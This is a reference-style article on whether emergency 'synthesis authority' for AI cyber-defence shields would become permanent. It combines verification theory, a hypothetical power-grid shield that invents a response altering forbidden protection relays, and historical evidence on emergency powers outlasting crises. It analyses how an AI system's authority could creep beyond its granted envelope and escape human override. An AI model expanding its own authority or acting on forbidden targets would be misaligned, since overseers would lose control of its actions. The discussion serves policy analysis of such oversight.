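# Whether crisis-time authority for AI defence systems to invent new responses becomes permanent

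## What it means to let an AI defence system invent a response in a crisis

An AI shield is an AI system that detects and counters attacks on systems a society depends on, such as power grids or computer networks. Some proposals would give shields two levels of authority. On an ordinary day, a shield could use only responses that engineers had checked in advance, called its pre-verified library. In a declared crisis, it could also create a new response and deploy it immediately. This extra permission, called synthesis authority, is supposed to end when the crisis does. But governments have often kept emergency powers long after the emergencies that justified them, so synthesis authority might become permanent too.

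Nobody has publicly documented an AI system that holds synthesis authority. Most of the evidence about what is likely to happen to such authority comes from law, politics and existing technical systems, and it applies to AI shields only by analogy.

### Active shields

Early writing on nanotechnology describes defences that fight back on their own. In *Engines Of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler worried about microscopic machines that copy themselves, which he expected to be far easier to design than any protection against them. He doubted that a "fixed wall" would hold against organised malice. He proposed a defence he called an active shield, made up of devices that would seek out and destroy intruders, somewhat like white blood cells.

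Drexler held a defensive shield to a much higher standard than an ordinary machine, because it has to cope with everything that intelligent opponents can design and build, not just nature and clumsy users. He proposed finding the threats in advance by having engineers, hobbyists and automated design systems test attackers against shields in sealed laboratories. He hoped that a year of automated design at a million times human speed might cover every physically possible threat. If that worked, the shield would not need to invent a response during a crisis.

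In discussing politics, Drexler described active shields as systems "designed to protect without threatening". His example is a missile defence in space that fires only at massive flights of missiles. No general commands it from day to day, it is useless for a blockade, and rival nations could inspect the design to confirm what it will not do. Inspection can reassure them because the system has such a narrow range of actions. It would reveal much less about what a system allowed to invent responses will do next year.

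The Foresight Institute's *7. Defend Against Physical Threats*, a book chapter from a non-profit that works on emerging technologies, revives the idea and adds a second fear. Cheap weapons might let a handful of people kill everyone, but a central power strong enough to prevent that could itself destroy or enslave everyone. The chapter therefore proposes a multipolar shield, in which many parties run components that watch one another and combine to shut down any that goes rogue. The parties would agree on the rules, then simulate and test them before all deploying at the same time. The chapter still acknowledges a "great fear that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover". According to the chapter, a takeover could come gradually, as an existing power extends its surveillance or force, and people in a shooting war would probably reconsider things they had earlier ruled out.

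Drexler and the Foresight paper both place testing and bargaining before deployment, but a response drafted during an attack has not been tested or bargained over.

### What "verified" means

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives "guaranteed" a fairly exact meaning, based on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the model. The strongest version is a formal proof that covers all inputs. If nobody can find one, the verifier may give an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as computing effort grows.

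For a power grid, the model would include the flow of electricity, the switches, the communication links and the actions an attacker could take. The specification might require that the grid's frequency stay within limits and that no hospital lose power. Verifying a response then means showing that, under the model, the probability that using it violates the specification is at most some small number ε.

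What the grid's operator cares about is the chance of harm in the real grid, and that is a bigger number. A simple bound shows why:

P(harm) ≤ ε + m + s

Here m is the chance that the real grid departs from the model in a way that matters, and s is the chance that the response does some harm the specification forgot to forbid. The verifier works only on ε. Suppose it proves a bound of one in a million, while the chance of a serious gap in the model is one in a hundred. The operator can then rely on no better than about one in a hundred, however elegant the proof. (The figures are invented.)

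Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge both weak points. Specifications tend to leave a gap between what people wrote and what they meant, especially in unprecedented situations, and designers should assume that conditions will drift from those they prepared for. They ask that the world model cover every future effect relevant to safety and err on the pessimistic side where possible, which would be difficult for a model of a national grid under attack. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, adds that a model can predict well and still be unsafe to act on. An error in what the system observes or remembers can lead to an unsafe decision and persist through later updates.

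Verification is still useful. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The engineers who used that theory were also relying on a model. But a verified response can still be a bad one if the model or the specification behind it is wrong.

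### Two tiers on a power grid

An imaginary shield guards a regional power grid and has 200 responses in its library. Some isolate a compromised part of the control network. Others reroute the operators' commands over a backup link, block outside addresses or set up decoys. Engineers have verified each response, and the shield may use any of them without human approval. This is standing authority, which applies whether or not anyone has declared a crisis.

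One winter evening, an attack comes that none of the 200 responses fits. The attacker has taken control of thousands of home batteries and is making them charge and discharge in step, which makes the grid's frequency swing. Each command looks legitimate on its own. The closest response in the library is to block the traffic, but that would freeze the batteries in whatever state they were in. The operator declares a crisis, and the shield drafts response 201, which changes the settings of protection relays in a dozen substations so that they disconnect neighbourhoods in rotation, for a few seconds at a time, to damp the swings. Protection relays disconnect equipment before a fault can destroy it. None of the 200 responses changes their settings, because a wrong setting can leave a transformer unprotected. The shield deploys response 201 within a minute, and the lights mostly stay on.

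Nobody has verified response 201 the way engineers verified the other 200. The shield may well have run it through the same grid model, but that model left out synchronised batteries, which is how the attack got through.

*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026), a July policy paper from Canada's Balsillie School of International Affairs, distinguishes traditional automation, which executes actions that someone approved in advance, from agentic AI, which assesses the situation and chooses among several permitted responses with no human sign-off at the moment of action. By that definition, the grid shield is agentic even outside a crisis, since it chooses among its 200 responses. Drafting a 201st goes further because it enlarges the set of possible actions that the engineers gave it. The paper stops short of that step. Its agentic systems stay within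 constraints that people fix at design time, and it describes even those systems, in their full form, as largely conceptual or at an early stage.

Yazdinejad and colleagues would have each operator write down an "autonomy envelope", which states what the system may do without human approval. It lists the permitted actions, the forbidden targets, the time limits that only a human can extend, and a safe state to fall back on. The system must never automatically alter the forbidden targets, which include protection relays, "except under emergency authority". They do not define that authority or name who may invoke it, and response 201 falls entirely inside the exception.

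Their general rule runs the other way. The system has to ask a human, or drop into a mode with reduced authority, as soon as any one of these conditions holds:

t > T, or confidence < τC, or risk > τR, or externality > τX

The Balsillie rule narrows the machine's powers when too much time has passed, the system's confidence in its own assessment is too low, the estimated risk is too high, or the effect on outsiders is too large. An attack that matches nothing in the library would very probably fail the confidence test, so the rule would narrow the machine's powers in the same unfamiliar conditions where synthesis authority widens them.

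### The case for and the case against

Part of the case for synthesis authority is speed. Yazdinejad and colleagues describe a "governance latency gap", which arises when safe operation requires action faster than human judgment, authorisation or accountability can work. A grid may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, while regulatory procedures take minutes or longer. Decisions on ordinary networks can also be slow compared with attacks. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems says an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by the security firm Elastic in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial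 infection.

A library of pre-approved responses is fast enough because the approval happens beforehand, so the need for speed alone does not justify letting a system invent response 201. But the library cannot answer an attack that nobody foresaw, and a finite list will always miss some attacks unless Drexler's laboratory contests exhaust the possibilities. If an attack is new but slow, engineers can draft the response themselves. Synthesis authority is worth having only when an attack is both new and too fast for them to do so.

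How often that happens is unclear, and current evidence gives the proposal little support. On 30 November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert about attackers who use AI agents to automate their work. According to the alert, which MeriTalk quotes, these tools increase the speed and scale of attacks and the variety of paths that attackers try, but do not change the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. This mainly supports having a fast library. Roth's remedy, withdrawing services and features that people do not need so that attackers have less to reach, requires no new authority. Still, the alert describes this year's attackers, and a single attack outside the library could bring down a grid.

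The case against begins with the inequality above, because a crisis of this kind increases every term in it. The model is more likely to be wrong, since the attack succeeded by doing something the model left out. The specification is more likely to have a hole, since the people who wrote it never pictured this situation. And the verifier has a minute instead of months, at a time when a mistake would do the most harm.

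An opponent who knew that an AI defence system improvises under pressure could stage a crisis to provoke a harmful response. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that in adversarial settings the attacker may be better than the defender at finding inputs that produce dangerous behaviour. The harmful response might also be hard to stop. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that autonomous cyber defences often lack a real-time override by design, because their value comes from acting at machine speed.

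Faster verification would reduce the conflict. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine their model of the world as they act and keep checking themselves against it, with guarantees that hold while the system is running. It points to partial results and presents the whole as a research direction. If it succeeded, response 201 could come with a certificate. But m would remain, because the certificate would rest on a model learned partly from data that the attacker might be tampering with.

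The value of 201 depends on what else is in the library. If the library has a crude but safe fallback for the battery attack, such as splitting the grid into separate islands, then 201 spares some customers an outage. Without such a fallback, 201 may save the grid. Operators who invest in good fallbacks will therefore have less reason to ask for synthesis authority.

### What exists at the end of 2026

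In their October 2026 paper, Nayak and colleagues looked for a defensive system that chose its own actions, to compare with eleven documented state cyber operations. They found none, so they scored a hypothetical system instead. Every publicly disclosed government system they located detected threats and raised alerts but left each action to a human analyst. Their examples are threat-hunting tools at CISA, the National Security Agency's Turbine family and pilots at the Department of Homeland Security. These are all American, and the search was a side task in a paper about weapons, so it cannot show what governments run in secret. It also leaves out private operators. Yazdinejad and colleagues say automated, real-time cyber defence is already in use, though it mostly follows predefined rules.

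Newer official advice still assumes that people make the decision. CISA's November alert urges organisations to name the staff authorised to contain an attack. US Cyber Command had taken a similar line in the spring. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that the command was testing varying levels of human oversight and had ruled out fully autonomous deployment.

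Governments' plans go further than the systems they have disclosed running. The White House cyber strategy of March 2026, which Just Security quotes, pledges to adopt agentic AI rapidly for network defence. In July, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced a system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks*, lists autonomous remediation among the system's six core functions. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reported that the director of GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, wants the capability operational within five years. The NCSC warns in *One does not simply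 defend agentically* that defenders cannot use AI in the same way attackers can.

Automatic patching, in which AI agents find a flaw and write the repair, is probably the closest existing practice to response 201. Defense One (2026) reported in May that a Pentagon official expects it to grow across industry and government. Like response 201, a patch for a newly discovered flaw isn't in any library. But defenders want the patch in place before anyone attacks, which leaves time to test it, while response 201 has to work during the attack.

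### Three routes to permanence

In the grid example, the batteries are quiet the morning after and the operator has declared the crisis over, but response 201 is still in the shield's files. The permission, or its effect, could then become permanent by three routes. This division is this reference's own; none of the works above makes it.

The simplest route to permanence is renewal, in which the permission stays in force because someone keeps extending it or because it never had an end date. For example, a grid operator might argue that the attackers are still at large and that it would be reckless to disarm now. By the third winter, nobody on the night shift may have run the grid without the system. A sunset clause, under which a power lapses on a set date unless someone renews it, is designed to address this problem.

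On the threshold route, the permission still applies only in a crisis and its wording never changes, but its trigger, the condition or decision that activates it, becomes easier to meet. In the first year, the trigger is a frequency swing that threatens a blackout. A few years later, an odd login at one substation is enough, and the shield spends 200 days a year in a state of crisis. A time limit on each episode doesn't prevent this, because every episode still ends on time. An after-action audit, a review of what the shield did under emergency authority and whether it was justified, is more likely to detect the change, provided that someone compares this year's crises with the first one.

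The library route is harder to see. Suppose the permission lapses on schedule and the trigger never moves. Someone still has to decide what to do with response 201. It worked, the same attackers may return next week, and deleting it seems unreasonable, so the engineers add it to the library, a step called promotion here. From then on, the shield may change relay settings in a dozen substations without anyone declaring an emergency. This is a significant change because none of the earlier 200 responses touched the relays. After ten such crises, the shield could routinely do much of what once required emergency authority, even with synthesis authority switched off. The immune system, to which Drexler's white blood cells belong, works the same way. It makes antibodies against germs it has never met, then keeps cells that can make them again.

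Growth of this kind is a ratchet only if a power that expands in a crisis stays larger afterwards than it would otherwise have been. Engineers add responses in calm years too. If response 201 passes the same verification as the other 200, the engineers have learned something from the crisis that they could have learned in a laboratory. The growth is a ratchet if 201 is added because the shield has already used it, after a lighter check than it would have faced had someone proposed it in peacetime.

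## How often emergency powers have outlasted emergencies in human governments

The idea of comparing a power with what it would otherwise have been comes from Robert Higgs, an American economic historian. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), Higgs argued that the US government grew in jumps during the twentieth century, especially in the two world wars and the Great Depression. After each crisis it shrank, but not all the way, a pattern he called a ratchet.

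Under his definition, government at the end of the retreat is smaller than at the peak of the crisis but larger than the pre-crisis trend would have made it. Write G₀ for the size of government when the crisis begins and g for the yearly rate at which it was growing until then. If the retreat ends after T years, the crisis has worked as a ratchet when

G₀(1 + g)^T < G(T) < G(peak)

The gap on the left must also last for years after the crisis. If government gradually returns to its old trend, the crisis had only a temporary effect.

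Comparing government after a crisis with government the day before it began is easier than estimating how it would have grown without the crisis, but it can mislead. In an invented example, an agency with 1,000 staff doubles to 2,000 in a crisis and is back down to 1,500 ten years after the crisis started. If it would otherwise have grown by 3% a year, it would have reached about 1,340, so the crisis added roughly 160 people. If it would otherwise have grown by 4.5% a year, it would have reached about 1,550, so the crisis left it slightly smaller than it would have been. Whether there was a ratchet therefore depends on a difference of 1.5 percentage points in assumed growth, and nobody can observe the growth that would have happened.

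How much a government appears to have grown also depends on the measure used. The Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank where Higgs is a senior fellow, puts federal employment at 1.9 million in January 1950 and 3 million in June 2024. The US population more than doubled in that time, so federal employees became a smaller share of it, while state and local employment grew much faster. In an article for Econlib, an economics website, Higgs accepts that no single measure captures a government's size. He distinguishes size from scope, meaning the number of matters a government tries to control, and from power, meaning its ability to enforce its will. These can change at different times. The Social Security Act of 1935, for example, widened the government's scope at once but took two decades to have a major effect on spending. Growth in an AI shield's library of responses would be hard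 to measure for the same reason. Adding one response to a library of 200 enlarges it by half a percent, even if the new response is the first one allowed to touch protection relays.

Higgs's article includes figures for government spending as a percentage of GDP, and three of his countries illustrate how hard it is to settle on a trend:

| Year | Sweden | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
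| 1913 | 10.4 | 12.7 | 7.5 |
| 1920 | 10.9 | 26.2 | 12.1 |
| 1937 | 16.5 | 30.0 | 19.7 |
| 1960 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 27.0 |
| 1980 | 60.1 | 43.0 | 31.4 |
| 1996 | 64.1 | 43.0 | 32.4 |

British government spending doubled as a share of GDP between 1913 and 1920, while spending in Sweden, which stayed out of the First World War, hardly changed, which fits the ratchet. But Swedish spending then rose from 31% to 60% of GDP between 1960 and 1980, in peacetime, leaving Sweden with a larger government than either of the countries that had fought. Perhaps government would have grown in rich democracies anyway, and the wars only made it grow sooner. The economist Tyler Cowen used Sweden as an objection to Higgs along these lines. Bryan Caplan, another economist, replied in a debate on Econlib (2014) that both wars were crises for Sweden even though it didn't fight in them, that its trend changed in the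 1930s, and that its government retreated only partly after 1945. The figures are consistent with both arguments, because we can't observe how Sweden would have developed without a world war nearby.

Higgs attributes the lasting growth largely to changed beliefs about what government should do, while the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that there is a general ratchet to explain. The question is hard to settle partly because people use "ratchet" for three different claims: that emergencies stay declared too long, that powers survive after an emergency has ended, and that each crisis starts from a higher level than the one before. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others, since an emergency can last for decades and leave no powers behind, or end after two years and leave a new constitution.

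### Emergencies that stay declared

The best-known emergencies lasted many years. The legal scholar Chrystie Swiney, in Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* (2020), lists states of emergency in Egypt from 1981 to 2012 and Algeria from 1992 to 2011. In the United States, President Harry Truman declared an emergency in 1950 over the fighting in Korea. The fighting stopped in 1953, but later presidents relied on the declaration to send troops to Vietnam, and it remained in force until 1976.

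A long state of emergency has not necessarily outlasted its cause. Algeria's lasted 19 years, but the country was in a civil war for much of the 1990s, so only part of that time counts as overrun. Lists of long emergencies rarely include those that ended on time, so they cannot be used to estimate how common the long ones are.

Congress tried to prevent more cases like Truman's with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) sets out the procedure. A president declares an emergency by sending a proclamation to Congress and publishing it, and must name the legal powers he intends to use. The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice that it continues. Congress can also vote to end it, but the president can veto that decision, and overriding the veto takes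 a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In 2019 Congress voted to end President Donald Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the measure and the emergency continued, according to *Спецрежимный президент*, an August 2026 article in the Russian daily Kommersant.

The Act has not stopped emergencies from lasting for decades. President Jimmy Carter declared one in November 1979, when Iran was holding American hostages. Iran released them in January 1981, but every president since Carter has renewed the declaration (Little, 2025), so the country has been in a state of emergency for almost 47 years.

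But most emergencies from that period did end. The Brennan Center, a New York policy institute, lists 33 that presidents declared between November 1979 and 14 September 2001 in *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), which it updated in June. Nine were still in force and 23 had ended. No president seems ever to have terminated or continued the other one, a second Iran emergency from 1980. More than half of the 23 had lasted less than five years. These figures somewhat overstate how often emergency powers ended, because at least five of the 23 were replaced by another emergency covering the same matter. Presidents declared an emergency called "Continuation of Export Control Regulations" six times to keep export rules in force when the statute behind them had lapsed, and the sixth, from August 2001, is among the nine still in force.

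A little over a quarter of these emergencies were still running at least 24 years after a president declared them. Nearly all of them concern foreign sanctions, however, and 31 of the 33 involved the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president block foreign property and transactions. An emergency declared to freeze drug traffickers' assets restricts daily life at home far less than Egypt's did, so fewer people have a reason to demand its end. The American list is therefore a poor guide to how long governments keep curfews or powers of detention.

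Renewing an emergency takes little effort. A Federal Register (2026) notice from September continues the 2018 emergency over foreign interference in elections for another year, on the grounds that the threat persists. That month Trump also renewed the emergency that George W. Bush declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* reports that Congress is supposed to consider such emergencies every six months, but that earlier reports found no evidence that it had done so properly. Even a missed deadline may not end an emergency for good. An emergency over Iran declared in 1995 technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, but the Brennan Center still lists it as in force.

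Little counts about 40 emergencies active in January 2025, when Trump began his second term. He has since declared more (WBHM, *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*), so the total is probably higher now. One of the newest, declared on 26 August 2026, is meant to protect the bulk-power system, the high-voltage part of the grid, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Kommersant reports that the order bans buying or installing foreign-made equipment that attackers could use to sabotage the grid or shut it down.

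The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a better sample, because many governments declared an emergency over the same event. *Pandemic states of emergency* (2022), published by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy, counted as many as 93 in March 2020. After 1 July 2020 the average number active was 51, almost half as many, although the later waves of infection were much larger than the first. This is evidence against the view that governments keep emergency powers whenever they get them, since the later waves gave them an excuse to do so.

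The later history of the other 51 is less clear. International IDEA's figures stop in early 2022, during the pandemic, and the organisation interprets the steady number after August 2020 as a sign that governments were repeatedly renewing their emergencies. The 51 were not always the same countries. Some let a first emergency lapse in mid-2020 and declared a second later that year, and some declared their third or fourth during the Omicron wave. These renewals and new declarations do not by themselves show that emergency powers outlasted the emergency, since the disease was still killing people. Congress terminated the U.S. emergency by law on 10 April 2023, a little over three years after the president declared it, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*.

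A fall in declared emergencies can also hide powers that governments kept in another form. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt (2022) found in *This Time is Different?* that many governments treated executive decrees as a substitute for a state of emergency during the first wave of the pandemic. A government that ended its emergency and carried on by decree would have lowered International IDEA's count without giving up any powers.

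Few states of emergency appear to outlast their legal time limits. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and classed 115, about 13%, as unlawful. An emergency counted as unlawful if the government broke the rules for declaring it, exceeded its powers during it, or let it run past the constitution's maximum term. Overruns therefore make up at most 13% of the sample, and probably less. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. The 13% excludes emergencies that governments lawfully extend for decades, as US presidents have done with Iran.

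There is strong evidence that some emergencies last far too long, but the evidence that most do is weak, and the American and pandemic figures both suggest that most don't.

### What remains after the emergency ends

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared a state of emergency in Turkey after the failed coup of July 2016, and it ended in July 2018. During the emergency, he detained thousands of people without trial, dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and changed the constitution to give the president more power (Bjørnskov and Voigt, *State of Emergency*, 2024). The constitutional change outlived the emergency, but a count of active emergencies would not include it.

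Governments can also keep emergency measures by moving them into ordinary law, as France did in 2017 after two years under a state of emergency. Or they can write new crisis powers into a statute from the start, as Congress did with the USA PATRIOT Act. Some of these measures are mundane, such as New York City's rent controls, one of Higgs's examples, which date from the Second World War.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, studied 850 emergencies around the world and measured how quickly each country returned to its earlier quality of institutions and protection of civil liberties. A "fair share" of countries returned very rapidly. Others took a long time, and some may never have returned in practice. Recovery was slower where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency.

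This is probably the most useful single result on whether powers stay, and it is evidence against any general rule that they do. However, it does not quite test Higgs's definition, because it uses the earlier level as the benchmark rather than the earlier trend. A country whose civil liberties were improving each year before an emergency could return to its old score and still be worse off than it would have been. A country already in decline could fail to return for reasons unrelated to the emergency.

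In *Autocratization by Decree*, a working paper from Sweden's V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. They found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. That increase is relative, so if the ordinary risk were a hypothetical 4% in a given year, an emergency would raise it to 7%, and most democracies under an emergency would still not erode.

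The size of the effect is also uncertain. The first edition of the same paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put it at 59%, with the same number of countries and the same years. Lührmann and Rooney compared an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of a disease and can also make the patient worse. A leader who already means to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as part of that plan, and the estimated effect of the emergency would then include some of what the leader was going to do anyway. Turkey, one of their examples, could fit either description.

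Case studies have the same problem. The Israel Democracy Institute examined five formerly stable democracies that had become much more autocratic. It found that emergencies had undermined them through formal emergency powers, equivalent powers under other names, and rhetoric that made measures sound urgent. This helps explain how the damage happens, but the study covers only countries where democracy had declined, so it cannot show how often a democracy declares an emergency and recovers.

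Natural disasters get around part of the difficulty, since no leader can cause an earthquake in order to declare an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, compared up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, in years when a disaster affected at least one person in a thousand. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on the advantages it offers the executive in an emergency. The score averages three things: the power to dissolve parliament, the power to suspend rights, and the power to seize property and censor the media. They then estimated, in simplified form,

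ln(killed) = α + β ln(affected) + γB + controls

where B is the constitution's score and the controls include income, population and type of government. If emergency powers helped governments save lives, γ should be negative. It came out at +0.81, with a standard error of 0.30. At that estimate, a constitution one standard deviation more generous to the executive goes with about 16% more deaths in a disaster of the same size. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the effect.

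Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power, but their data do not show this directly. Countries with weak institutions may tend to have both generous emergency clauses and poor rescue services, and the controls may not fully account for this. Declaring an emergency had no significant effect of its own, although the estimate was imprecise. The paper is good evidence that extra powers do not reliably produce a better response, which by analogy is a caution for designers of AI defence systems. It offers only indirect evidence on whether the powers last.

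The closest thing to a test of whether pandemic measures persisted comes from the American states. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste* uses yearly counts of state regulatory restrictions and reports that those related to COVID-19 grew by 0.41% between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72% between 2020 and 2021. Democratic-leaning states accounted for most of the increase, and differences in income or demographics did not explain the pattern. The study presents this as a ratchet, but its figures stop in 2021, two years before the federal emergency ended, so they cannot show whether the restrictions were later lifted. To show a ratchet, researchers would have to count the restrictions again now and compare them with a trend from well before 2020.

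During the pandemic, many people feared its lasting effects on government. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* judged 48 countries to be at high risk of democratic decline. International IDEA worried that governments in countries such as Hungary, Serbia and Turkey could later use laws against misinformation to suppress ordinary dissent. These were forecasts, and a government may keep such a law without having abused it.

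There is moderate evidence that emergency powers outlast the emergency in some countries, particularly where the constitution gives the executive a lot to gain. No one has shown that this is the normal outcome.

### Whether each crisis starts from a higher level

Existing emergency powers can give a government a head start in the next crisis. Officials drew on Truman's Korean War emergency during the Vietnam War, and they later applied the sanctions framework that Bush ordered against terrorists after 11 September 2001 to new problems. Julie Myers Wood, a senior Treasury official in the years after Bush's order, wrote in a passage quoted by Truthout, "No one decided the framework should be permanent and designed it accordingly." She added that none of its authorities was written with Venezuela or fentanyl in mind.

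The number of American emergencies in force has risen. The dates in the Brennan Center's list imply that there were two at the start of 1985, five at the start of 1990 and 17 at the start of 2001, excluding the unresolved one from 1980. By January 2025 there were around 40.

Applying Higgs's definition requires estimating how much of that rise would have happened anyway, and for sanctions the answer may be most of it. Since the 1980s, presidents have come to use sanctions as a routine tool of foreign policy, and US law requires a declared emergency for many of them. The emergencies over Burma, Sudan and Sierra Leone's diamonds did not build on one another. Emergency powers accumulated because presidents declared new emergencies faster than they ended old ones, not because any particular crisis ratcheted the powers upwards.

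Emergency provisions have also spread through constitutions. Voigt's *Contracting for Catastrophe* reports that around 70% of countries had explicit provisions at the end of the Second World War and around 90% by 2000, and that the share has stayed level since. Constitutions also list more and more conditions that justify an emergency, which makes emergencies easier to declare. But dozens of new states wrote constitutions in those decades, often borrowing from existing ones, and drafting fashions could explain much of the change. To support the idea of a ratchet, researchers would need to show that countries widened their provisions after a crisis, and did so more than similar countries that had no crisis.

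The remaining evidence is Higgs's own history of the United States, which rests on a handful of very large crises in one country, two of them world wars. For spending at least, the Swedish figures suggest that peacetime politics can produce growth just as large. The claim that each crisis starts from a higher level therefore has the weakest support of the three. It is plausible, and in a few cases officials did reuse old powers as it predicts, but nobody has separated the effect of crises from the trend across many countries.

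Unlike historians, the operator of an AI shield could record, before the first crisis, how quickly engineers add responses to the library in calm years and what those responses are allowed to affect. Any trend drawn from these records would still be an estimate.

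## Why emergency powers persist, and whether the causes apply to AI systems

An operator could learn from records like these that an AI defence system's authority had grown, but not why nobody took it back. Higgs argues that governments' emergency measures persist because a crisis creates groups of people who gain from them and then work to keep them.

### What holds emergency powers in place

Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, compares ordinary politics to a river jammed with logs, and a crisis to a flood. In ordinary times, almost every proposal that matters has organised opponents who can usually block or weaken it. In a crisis, frightened people demand that the government act, and since few of them know what it should do, they leave the choice to officials. Interest groups also stop blocking one another, because each can now get its favourite measure if it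 lets the others have theirs.

Much of what governments adopt in a crisis was prepared beforehand. Higgs says the Patriot Act of 2001 was mostly a collection of powers the Department of Justice had long wanted, and the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 was mostly subsidies farm lobbies had long wanted. He calls people who use a crisis this way opportunists, whether they work inside or outside government, and he thinks their actions create the ratchet. Because everyone is in a hurry, insiders have the advantage, above all the president and the few people with access to him.

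When the danger fades, the public loses patience, and the opportunists have to defend what they gained. By then they often belong to what political scientists call an iron triangle: a legislative committee, a government bureau, and the private groups that profit from the bureau's work. They can defend an emergency programme by finding a new threat for it. American military spending had risen from about 1% of GDP in 1940 to more than 40% at the peak of the Second World War, and a return to the old level would have forced hundreds of generals and admirals to retire. Higgs finds it unsurprising that military leaders immediately saw a need for much larger forces to face the Soviet Union. They can also find the programme a new mission. The War Finance Corporation, which steered capital to essential industries in the First World War, financed exports to Europe afterwards. The Emergency Fleet Corporation,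 which built merchant ships for the same war, became a government shipping line.

Defenders of an emergency measure start with an advantage because people fight harder to keep a benefit than to win it. Congress also finds it much easier to pass a statute than to repeal one. Higgs ranks the gains an opportunist can make from least to most potent: new personnel, policies, agencies, statutes and court decisions. A measure can move up this ranking. President Richard Nixon created a Federal Energy Office to deal with the 1973 energy crisis, Congress gave its successor a basis in statute in 1974, and by 1977 it had become the Department of Energy.

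Higgs puts the most weight on changed beliefs. The young men he knew growing up in the 1950s thought of military conscription much as they did drunk drivers, as a bad thing that sometimes happens, although Americans had lived without a draft between 1919 and 1939. People who believe the government handled a crisis well are also more willing to give it new tasks. But the process he describes depends on a public that already looks to government first in an emergency, so his theory doesn't predict a ratchet everywhere. And because he mostly picks measures that survived, his examples show how a power can last, but not how often its defenders win.

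### Whether there is a ratchet at all

In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule (2003) defend judges who defer to the executive in wartime. Civil libertarians had objected that deference does lasting damage because each emergency leaves the executive with more power than before. Posner and Vermeule reply that this ratchet theory lacks a mechanism, assumes that people behave irrationally, attributes to emergencies changes that had other causes, and takes for granted that a ratchet would be bad.

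A mechanical ratchet has a pawl, a catch that stops the wheel from turning back. Posner and Vermeule complain that the ratchet theory supplies no equivalent for constitutional powers, so it doesn't explain why a president's powers would rise with fear but not fall when calm returns. Courts do sometimes reduce these powers. *Holmes on Emergencies* describes how Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote opinions that first upheld emergency rent control and then invalidated it. But a court can strike down a measure and leave the precedent in place. Higgs points out that the Supreme Court's decisions in favour of rent control in the First World War period still carry legal weight, and Bradley (2013) notes the worry that such precedents could distort the law in normal times.

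The complaint about a missing mechanism looks weaker for agencies and statutes, where the difficulty of repeal and people's efforts to keep what they have together prevent reversal fairly well. Novak (2025) tries to supply another mechanism in *Endogenous Ratcheting*. According to the summary published by the Independent Institute, creative actors combine self-interest with moral argument to entrench the privileges they gained during a crisis. But the difficulty of repeal protects every statute, including those that restrain the executive, so it produces growth only if crises mostly push in one direction. Reversal is also possible, since many of the countries that Bjørnskov and Voigt studied returned very rapidly to their earlier level of civil liberties.

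The complaint about rationality is that people who consent to new powers in an emergency would have to be implausibly foolish. Presumably, anyone who knew that the powers would never come back would refuse them or insist on limits. Legislators often do insist. Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, followed three laws that Congress and the British Parliament passed after terrorist attacks, and found that the executive got substantially less than it requested each time:

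- Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised force against those responsible and those who had harboured them. It refused the White House's request for authority to pre-empt any future terrorism or aggression.
- The first draft of the Patriot Act would have let the attorney general detain foreigners indefinitely without review by a judge. Congress allowed seven days and added the review.
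- After the London bombings of July 2005, Tony Blair's government tried to raise the maximum detention of terrorism suspects from 14 days to 90, and the House of Commons defeated it.

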